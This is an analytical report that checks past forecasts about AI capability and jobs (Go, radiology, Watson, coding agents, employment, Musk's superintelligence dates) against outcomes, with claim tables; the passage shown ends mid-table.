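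The most direct evidence comes from *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, while its own employees say the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both can be true, since average performance can improve while performance on hard cases gets worse, but Zuckerberg's claim was about the hard cases.

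Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how much hateful content users see, how much the company acts on and how much of that it finds before anyone complains. A better test would be the share of all hate speech that its software catches, which its engineers were estimating in 2019. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the new tool misses the same posts as the software that removes them, the published figure will be too low.

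### Ability and use

Eight of the nine claims in the table are about what a system can do, and four of those count towards the tally and have known outcomes. Hsu's claim and Zuckerberg's claim about blind people both came true on time, IBM's came true a few weeks late, and Lee Sedol's was wrong. Gates's claim, the only one about what people would use, was wrong by a wide margin.

One claim is too few for a comparison, but there is good reason to expect forecasts of use to be less accurate. AlphaGo had to win only one match, while Gates's forecast depended on hundreds of millions of people giving up typing, which already worked. When he spoke, his company's speech software was handling most directory-assistance calls in the United States, so he was right that the technology was useful but wrong about how many people would prefer it.

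Companies can also choose to use AI for a task before it can do the task well. By June 2026 AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). A forecast that Meta would rely on AI for this work would have come true even if its employees' doubts about the quality are justified.

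### Claim table

The main tally excludes row G7 because Levy was forecasting more than ten years ahead. Lee Sedol appears as a commentator because a Go player fits none of the five source types.

| No. | Date | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due date | Source type | Wording | Stake | Verdict and year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Oct 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Microsoft | IEEE Spectrum | A Go machine of world-champion strength within 10 years | Oct 2017 | Company researcher | Hedged | Direct | On time, 2016 (slip factor 0.8) |
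| G2 | 21 Feb 2008 | Bill Gates, Microsoft | AP | More searches by speech than by keyboard in five years | 21 Feb 2013 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.2) |
| G3 | Apr 2009 | IBM spokesman | Scientific American | Watson plays a final *Jeopardy!* match in 2010 | 31 Dec 2010 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Late, 2011 (slip factor 1.0) |
| G4 | 7 Feb 2010 | Franz Och, Google | The Times | Speech-to-speech translation works reasonably well in a few years | 7 Feb 2015 | Company researcher | Hedged | Direct | Unclear |
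| G5 | Mid-2015 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Computing | Computers tell blind people what is in a picture within 10 years | Mid-2025 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | On time, 2016 (slip factor 0.1) |
| G6 | Apr 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | BigDATAwire | Computers better than people at seeing, hearing and language in five to 10 years | Apr 2026 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Unclear |
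| G7 | Before 2016, recalled Feb 2016 | David Levy | HuffPost UK | No program at world-champion level in Go until about 2035 | 31 Dec 2034 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Overtaken, 2016 |
| G8 | 22 Feb 2016 | Lee Sedol | AP | AlphaGo will not beat him in March 2016 | 15 Mar 2016 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Overtaken, 2016 |
| G9 | 10 Apr 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Washington Examiner | AI tools that handle some nuances of hate speech and flag it more accurately in five to 10 years | 10 Apr 2028 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |

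## Medicine and robots

Geoffrey Hinton made the most famous forecast about AI in medicine at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years.

### The forecast and the advice

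The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, judges Hinton's forecast and his advice separately. Predicting whether software could learn to interpret scans fell within Hinton's field, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how many scans patients need and who is responsible for mistakes. The advice follows from the forecast only if reading scans is most of a radiologist's job and faster reading means hospitals need fewer radiologists.

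Most people forget that Hinton, after saying five years, added that it might take ten. He repeated both figures to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. Under the conversion rule for ranges, the longer period counts, so the forecast's deadline is late 2026. In 2024 a trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted "my job would be obsolete by now". Hinton's advice implied that forecast about employment, but he did not state it.

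Two similar forecasts from 2016 gave no date, so nobody can score their accuracy. An oncologist wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists". Andrew Ng told The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants.

### Reading the scans

Software has come closest to Hinton's forecast in breast screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, covers two kinds of comparison between radiologists and software working alone. Software did better in reader studies, where radiologists read a set of test images. The usual measure is the chance of rating a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without, and the pooled figures were 0.87 for software and 0.81 for radiologists. But software was only about as accurate as the decisions radiologists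 had made in real screening programmes. Those decisions are the better test, because radiologists in a clinic can often see a woman's earlier mammograms and know that a patient depends on the answer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which followed 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

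Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Both groups had the same specificity, 98.5%, which is the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared. The first pair of figures depends on interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the cancers found at screening at 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. The share caught is therefore

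6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74% without.

Most of the improvement comes from cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women and 0.2 fewer interval cancers, though chance could explain the difference in interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some were probably slow-growing cancers caught early, and some might never have done harm. The European panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

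The trial didn't test Hinton's claim directly, because radiologists still read every mammogram, but it showed that radiologists with software can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, with 44% less reading. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes a British trial in which software replaced the second reader with equal accuracy and 46% less human reading. Software has also begun to work alone on the easiest cases. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a European certificate of September 2026 lets software from the company Vara report on normal mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist's review.

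Radiologists also read scans that could show any of hundreds of diseases. Researchers at Ashoka University in India test AI models on difficult cases like these. In the first version of their exam, from September 2025, radiologists beat every model on every type of scan. On CT scans, which combine many X-ray images, radiologists got 79% right and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 22%, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Within three months Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken trainee radiologists.

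The second version has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The researchers add new models as they appear, so the gap may already be smaller.

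Hinton's forecast that software would do better than radiologists has not yet come true, though it misses fairly narrowly. Software reads screening mammograms about as well as radiologists do and comes close to them on hard cases. The forecast would have been much further off with a five-year deadline, since the Swedish trial was still recruiting in late 2021.

### The radiologists who trained anyway

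The advice did much worse than the forecast. The 17.3% rise that AI Forecast Ledger cites took the number of American radiologists to 36,024 in 2023. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's estimate of about 10% growth over the past ten years. In May 2026 American employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

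Some hospitals added radiologists much faster than the profession grew. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

American radiologists train for five or six years, so someone who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2022, during a shortage. If American hospitals had taken his advice and stopped training radiologists at the end of 2016, four or five classes would be missing by now. Assuming about 1,000 radiologists a year, that is more than a tenth of the 2023 workforce.

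Warnings about AI may have deterred some students from radiology. Graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, which Wachter blames on fear of AI in *Premature Autopsy*. The number of American students choosing the field had nearly doubled by 2024. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported that hospitals offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, but fewer people applied.

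*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. This shortage isn't evidence against Hinton's claim, because technologists take scans and don't interpret them.

### Hinton's own post-mortem

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

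He was harder on himself a year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days interpreting scans. He had also assumed that faster reading would mean fewer readers, but cheaper reading led to more scans.

A rough calculation shows how much those two mistakes matter. Gans quotes an estimate by the writer Deena Mousa that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time. Suppose software cut reading time for every kind of scan by 44%, as it cut the reading in Swedish breast screening. That would save 0.44 × 1/3, or about 15% of a radiologist's time. The saving would disappear once the workload grew by 1 / (1 − 0.147) − 1, or about 17%. Caseloads in the United States grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would have needed more radiologists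 even with software that good.

Hinton now remembers a stronger forecast than the one he made. In the interview he said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This remembered version is a claim about use, and it failed completely. He also said he had made the remark in just a lecture at a hospital, but Gans has posted a video of him making it on stage at the conference. He may have said it in both places, since he also told Mukherjee in 2017 that he had said it at a hospital.

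He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but gives no date. Asked whether there will be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know.

### What slowed the software down

The training data was labelled for one disease at a time, so each product was built to detect one disease. Wachter describes a radiologist who watched a demonstration of software for detecting arm fractures. The software found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because nobody had trained it on that bone. A hospital would need dozens of such products, each costing up to tens of thousands of dollars a year, to cover what one radiologist checks for when reading an image.

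American companies also need a separate regulatory approval for each medical condition, which takes many months and can cost more than $1 million. If they retrain a model, they may need to apply again.

Payment rules and liability also discourage hospitals from replacing doctors with software. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that relied on software alone would lose the income. Private insurers worry that faulty software would repeat one mistake, such as missing a tumour, across thousands of patients, harming far more people than a single careless doctor would.

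Doctors' reactions to software can also undo its benefits. In the 1990s American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms, but its accuracy fell sharply in everyday use. Wachter attributes the drop to doctors who, afraid of missing a cancer, ordered biopsies when the computer flagged something they would otherwise have called harmless. Beger and colleagues cite a newer experiment with 140 radiologists, some of whom did worse with AI than without it. Neither experience nor specialty predicted who would benefit.

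### Radiology in 2035

Beger and colleagues wrote their article to set out their disagreement about what comes next. All three expect AI to do far more of the routine reading by 2035. Amine Korchi, a radiologist, thinks demand for scans will grow faster than AI saves time, so there will be more radiologists. Jan Beger, who works for the scanner maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists, each handling harder cases. Christoph Agten, also a radiologist, expects software to read routine scans by itself while a large group of modestly paid doctors audits the results remotely.

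Korchi's forecast is closest to what has happened since 2016. But in Agten's version, a doctor would no longer have to read every scan. That requirement has protected the profession so far, and Vara's certificate is a small step toward removing it.

### Watson and the doctors

Unlike Hinton's prediction, IBM's prediction about Watson came true on schedule, but IBM still had trouble with the product. In February 2011, days after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM said it expected to sell medical products based on the technology within 18 to 24 months. Two years later it presented one for choosing cancer treatments, developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital in New York.

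MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent about $62 million on its own project using IBM's Watson and halted it in 2016, before doctors could use it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's treatment advice as unsafe. Doctors had trained Watson largely on invented cases. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm.

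Watson's developers had far less to train it on for cancer treatment than for quiz questions, and no quick way to check its advice. A quiz clue has one right answer, which the host reads out seconds later, but a cancer treatment may take years to succeed or fail, and doctors often disagree about which one was best.

The investor Vinod Khosla made a broader claim in 2012. In some versions technology would replace 80% of doctors, and in others 80% of what doctors do. These claims differ greatly, since software could read every scan and still leave radiologists with two-thirds of their job.

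### Drones, home robots and hands

Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, said in December 2013 that drones might be delivering parcels in four or five years. Amazon made a trial delivery to a customer in England three years later. Regular deliveries in the United States began only in late 2022, which gives a slip factor of 9 / 5 = 1.8 if he meant a regular service. Regulation caused much of the delay. American rules generally required someone on the ground to keep the drone in sight, which removes most of the benefit of delivering by drone.

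In 2006, South Korea's government predicted that every home would have a robot between 2015 and 2020. Actual ownership fell far short of that, even counting robot vacuum cleaners.

The table below, like the one for driverless cars, leaves out untraced claims, which in this section are those of IBM, Khosla, Bezos and the South Korean government. The dates and figures this section gives for those claims are the commonly repeated ones.

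A useful home robot has to handle cups, clothes and door handles, and robot hands are still poor at this. Engineers can train software on millions of photographs, but they have very few recordings of what a hand feels when a glass starts to slip. Brooks predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also predicts that walking humanoid robots will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. This second claim is hard to refute because he could say that any safe robot used a new kind of mechanical system.

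The same limit protects some radiologists. Agten expects those who perform procedures to keep their value because AI can't guide a needle. Hospitals seem to want more of them. First-year training places in interventional radiology, in which doctors use live images to guide procedures, rose from 52 in 2025 to 70 in 2026, according to AuntMinnie (2026).

### Claim table

The main tally excludes row M2, which is advice, and row M3, which repeats M1. Brooks first published claims M7 and M8 in March 2025, more than ten years before their due date, so the table uses his January 2026 restatement. Korchi and Agten appear as commentators, as Lee Sedol did.

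| No. | Date | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due date | Source type | Wording | Stake | Verdict and year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Late 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto and Google | Conference video | Deep learning does better than radiologists within five years, perhaps 10 | Late 2026 | Academic | Flat | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.0) |
| M2 | Late 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Conference video | Stop training radiologists, because there are plenty already | About 2022, when new trainees would qualify | Academic | Flat | Direct | Not yet |
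| M3 | 2017 | Geoffrey Hinton | The New Yorker | Deep learning does better than radiologists in five years, perhaps 10 | 2027 | Academic | Flat | Direct | Open |
| M4 | July 2026 | Christoph Agten, radiologist | *Three Futures* | AI reads routine scans by itself by 2035, with people auditing it | 31 Dec 2035 | Commentator | Hedged | None apparent | Open |
| M5 | July 2026 | Amine Korchi, radiologist | *Three Futures* | More radiologists in 2035, despite AI | 31 Dec 2035 | Commentator | Hedged | None apparent | Open |
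| M6 | July 2026 | Jan Beger, GE HealthCare | *Three Futures* | Fewer radiologists in 2035, because of AI | 31 Dec 2035 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |
| M7 | 1 Jan 2026 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | Robot hands in use stay far worse than human hands | 1 Jan 2036 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Open |
| M8 | 1 Jan 2026 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | Walking humanoids stay too unsafe to be near people, without new mechanical systems | 1 Jan 2036 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Open |

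## Software, office work and machines smarter than people

Geoffrey Hinton was nearly right about what software would be able to do with a scan but badly wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would want. Some forecasts about office work are likewise about whether an AI system can write a program or finish a project, while others are about whether employers will stop paying people to do it. Executives often make both kinds of forecast in one interview.

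### An engineer by the end of 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". Fortune (2025) included his hedges, but anyone judging whether the prediction came true still has to choose a test that a mid-level engineer would pass.

The nearest thing to one comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR collects software tasks, works out how long skilled people need for each, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

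According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in mid-January 2026, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, managed about 12 hours. If a mid-level engineer is someone who can take on a full day's work, no model qualified by Zuckerberg's deadline, but one did by early March 2026. By that definition, his prediction was off by about two months, a slip factor of 1.2.

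The 12-hour figure is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection has few tasks that long and the human times for many of them are guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. She still concluded that her January forecast, a 24-hour record by the end of 2026, was much too low.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, a half-hour task is barely harder than a two-minute one, but beyond half an hour the difficulty climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, so the recent gains probably represent more progress than the early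 ones.

A stricter grader would object to the 50% success rate, because an engineer who failed half of their assignments wouldn't keep the job. METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that length reached three hours only in April 2026. By the 80% standard, Zuckerberg's claim is still "not yet". It is listed in the table as "late" because "effectively" and "sort of" allow a loose reading, but this is one of the table's more generous verdicts.

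In late April 2025 Zuckerberg said AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving the goalposts. His claim had shifted slightly, from how good the AI would be to how much of the code it would write. The second claim was due at the end of October 2026. By then AI's share of merged code in DX's survey had passed half, and Meta's share is probably no lower, so the verdict is "on time". He also expected AI to write better code than a very good engineer on the team, but the survey doesn't measure quality.

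### The first agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes the sentence but also says he predicted that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025.

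AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim as missed. That seems harsh, since the arrival of "the first" agents is a low bar. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported a year later that software engineers had adopted it widely. But the claim also included a material change in what companies produce, which wide adoption alone doesn't show, so the verdict here is "unclear".

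Outside software, agents could do very little in 2025. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with what a paid professional had delivered, and an agent's score was the share of projects where its work was at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects.

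In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, about twice as much as the next best model, The Decoder reported. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November. Within 13 months, the share of projects on which agents matched professionals had risen from one in forty to two in five. Altman would have had a much stronger case if he had written the same sentence about 2026.

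The index is less informative about whole jobs. A freelance project begins with a written brief and ends with a file that someone can compare with another file. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work "a paying client would actually accept". Most office jobs also involve finding out what the client wants, which the index doesn't measure.

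### Replacing programmers

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told a Washington conference on 10 April 2025 that within a year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers". He said the whole industry believed this, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. His forecast about mathematics that summer was far more accurate.

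At the end of the year, people still wrote most of the code at the companies DX surveyed, so AI was far from replacing most programmers. Months later, even at Anthropic, Claude was leading only about a quarter of research and development work.

The national unemployment rate alone couldn't have settled the question. Suppose that 1.7 million Americans develop software, in a labour force of about 170 million. If four in five of them lost their jobs and found no other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary swings in the economy can be that large.

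Other executives worded their forecasts about programmers so that they could hardly be proved wrong. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, said it was "possible" that most developers would not be coding "24 months from now, or some amount of time", and added that he couldn't say exactly when. Windows Central quoted him in an article about Zuckerberg's prediction. The claim table omits his forecast because "or some amount of time" removes the deadline.

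Boris Cherny of Anthropic told a podcast in early 2026 that the title "software engineer" would "start to go away" by the end of the year and be replaced by "builder". Fortune also reported his warning that this would be painful for many people. His prediction will probably come true whatever happens to software engineers, because a title starts to go away as soon as one company drops it.

### Jobs in late 2026

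Three larger forecasts about work have not yet reached their deadlines. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said in February 2026 that AI would be able to do most or all professional office tasks within 12 to 18 months. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese investor and former head of Google China, said in 2017 that AI would replace half of all jobs in ten years. The claim table omits all three because the wording here is the commonly repeated version and has not been traced to its source.

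Suleyman's forecast is the easiest to misquote. He predicted that AI would be able to do white-collar tasks, but a Fortune headline gave 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated". The forecast could come true while every office still employs people, as breast screening shows. His belief in it doesn't depend on superhuman AI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd".

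Both sides can find support in the American job figures for November 2026. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that most people who wanted a job already had one.

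The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, and people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. AI might have discouraged some of them, although retirement or lower immigration could also have shrunk the labour force. Even if all 1 million were still looking, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. To reach the bottom of Amodei's range, about 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed by May 2030.

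The change he described could happen with little effect on the overall rate. If companies kept their experienced staff and stopped hiring graduates, a small group would suffer badly while the national figure barely moved. His claim about entry-level jobs should therefore be judged separately, using figures on young graduates, and his claim about unemployment using the national rate.

Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment or economic output so far. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected but too few to eliminate office work. AI has also created some jobs. Rainey says investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 workers in November. Forecasters who expected slower change than the executives did often pointed to obstacles that outsiders don't see. One expert quoted by Gizmodo wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually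 doing it".

### Smarter than whom?

On 8 April 2024 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and the AI company xAI, gave a live interview to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes another answer from the interview, in which he defined artificial general intelligence as "smarter than the smartest human" and predicted it would arrive "next year, within two years", which means by April 2026 at the latest.

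Whether Musk's date was right depends on what "smarter" means. If one skill is enough, machines were smarter than any human by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. If breadth matters, Musk may have been right. No one person has a chatbot's range across law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, so a good model might have beaten everyone alive on an exam covering all of them by the end of 2025.

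On the strictest reading, AI is smarter than people only if it matches the best person at every kind of thinking, and there is good evidence that it does not. In November 2026, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By then AI was solving mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

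The way companies train the models explains how these results fit together. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way. AI therefore looks smartest on the tests that are easiest to score, and a grader who relies on those tests will judge capability claims true too early.

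A grader outside the companies might also recognize too late that a claim has come true. In October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data, and METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If a lab did build a machine smarter than any human, the public might not learn the date until months later, as happened with AlphaGo's first win over a professional.

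The Forecasting Research Institute tried to make the idea of machines smarter than people checkable by listing achievements. In its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts on its panel gave this scenario a 23% chance, Gizmodo reports. These achievements are easier to check than "smarter", although a cancer cure would also have to go through clinical trials, which take years no matter how capable the AI is.

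A simpler way to judge Musk's claim is to use his own standard. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, so he evidently didn't think it had arrived in 2025. Nothing had changed that by April 2026, and METR's November results suggest that nothing has since, so the verdict is "not yet".

### Musk's dates

Musk had been giving dates for some time. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that working with AI at Tesla made him confident that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans", and he thought this was less than five years away. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* carried the interview in full. *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* (Cuthbertson, 2020) changed "vastly smarter" to "overtake" in its headline, which is easier to achieve. Musk also said that things would get "unstable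 or weird", which is too vague to score.

| When Musk spoke | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than everyone combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | By July 2025 ("vastly smarter than humans") | No date |
| 2023 | 2028 or 2029 ("superintelligence") | No date |
| April 2024 | About the end of 2025, or April 2026 | About April 2029 |
| Late 2024 | End of 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
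| July 2026 | No date | About July 2031 |

The 2023 date is from Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than 'Any Human'*, the dates for late 2024 are from Gizmodo, and NDTV reported the Davos remarks. The last row comes from *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of Musk's interview with The Economist.

In the first column, Musk moved his date in both directions, though people usually accuse him of pushing deadlines back. In 2023 he moved it back by three or four years, and in 2024, as chatbots improved quickly, he brought it forward again, almost to where it had been in 2020. Both his original date and his decision to return to it were wrong. In January 2026 he still put it one to two years away, about the same as in April 2024.

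The second column is more regular. In April 2024 he said five years, and in July 2026 he said about five years, so the predicted date moved back by about 27 months in 27 months. By most measures, progress since 2024 has been faster than expected, so slow progress probably doesn't explain why he repeated the estimate. He more likely uses "five years" to mean "fairly soon".

Musk could also gain from people believing him. In 2020 he was already developing brain implants that he said might let people compete with superintelligent AI, so the claim table lists him as having a direct stake even in the claim he made before he had an AI company.

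### Claims still open

| Claim | Due date | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherny: the title "software engineer" starts to go away | 31 Dec 2026 | One company's change of title would be enough |
| Suleyman: AI can do most or all professional office tasks | Aug 2027 | The best model matches professionals on 41% of freelance projects |
| Lee: AI replaces half of jobs | Late 2027 | US unemployment is 4.0% |
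| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 31 Dec 2027 | Strong in coding and mathematics, weak at judgment and at anything that needs hands |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 31 Dec 2027 | As above, with a higher bar |
| Altman: artificial general intelligence in the current president's term | 20 Jan 2029 | Depends on the definition |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia: AI passes every human test | 2029 | Radiologists still beat every model on the hardest exam of their field |
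| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs go, 10% to 20% unemployment | May 2030 | US unemployment is 4.0% |
| Schmidt: superintelligence | Apr 2031 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes it likelier |

Amodei's claim at Davos in January 2025 about "almost all humans at almost all things" is more modest than Musk's, because a machine could satisfy it and still lose to the best specialist in every field. But "things" presumably includes cooking and nursing, where robots have a long way to go. If he meant only work done on a computer, the Remote Labor Index is the best guide, and its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months gives the claim a real chance of coming true by the end of 2027.

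Altman told Bloomberg that artificial general intelligence would "probably get developed during this president's term", VentureBeat reported in January 2025. The term needs a definition before anyone can check his claim in 2029. Musk uses it for a machine smarter than the smartest person, while most researchers use it for one about as capable as an ordinary person in all areas. These could arrive several years apart, so whether Altman is right could depend on the definition.

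AI Forecast Ledger also lists Huang's forecast as pending. Unlike the other forecasts in the table, it concerns exams, which already exist and have pass marks. Its weakness is the word "every", since one obscure test that no model passes would refute it.

Among the claims in this group whose deadlines have passed, those about capability mostly missed by much less than those about jobs. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, and the claims about code fit that range fairly well. Schmidt's one-year forecast about programmers doesn't, because it is far off however loosely we read the deadline.

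### Claim table

Rows S7 and S8 use the earlier verdicts on Amodei's claims about code. The main tally leaves out S2, S8, S11, S12 and S14 because they are repeats. Schmidt is listed as a company leader because SAN introduced him as Google's former chief and he claimed to speak for the industry.

| No. | Date | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due date | Source type | Wording | Stake | Verdict and year achieved |
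|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | July 2020 | Elon Musk, Tesla | The New York Times | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.3) |
| S2 | 8 Apr 2024 | Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | BusinessLIVE | AI smarter than the smartest human next year, or within two years | 8 Apr 2026 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.3) |
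| S3 | Jan 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | NDTV | First AI agents join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | 31 Dec 2025 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Unclear |
| S4 | Jan 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Bloomberg | Artificial general intelligence during the president's term | 20 Jan 2029 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |
| S5 | Jan 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fortune | An AI that is effectively a mid-level engineer in 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Late, 2026 (slip factor 1.2) |
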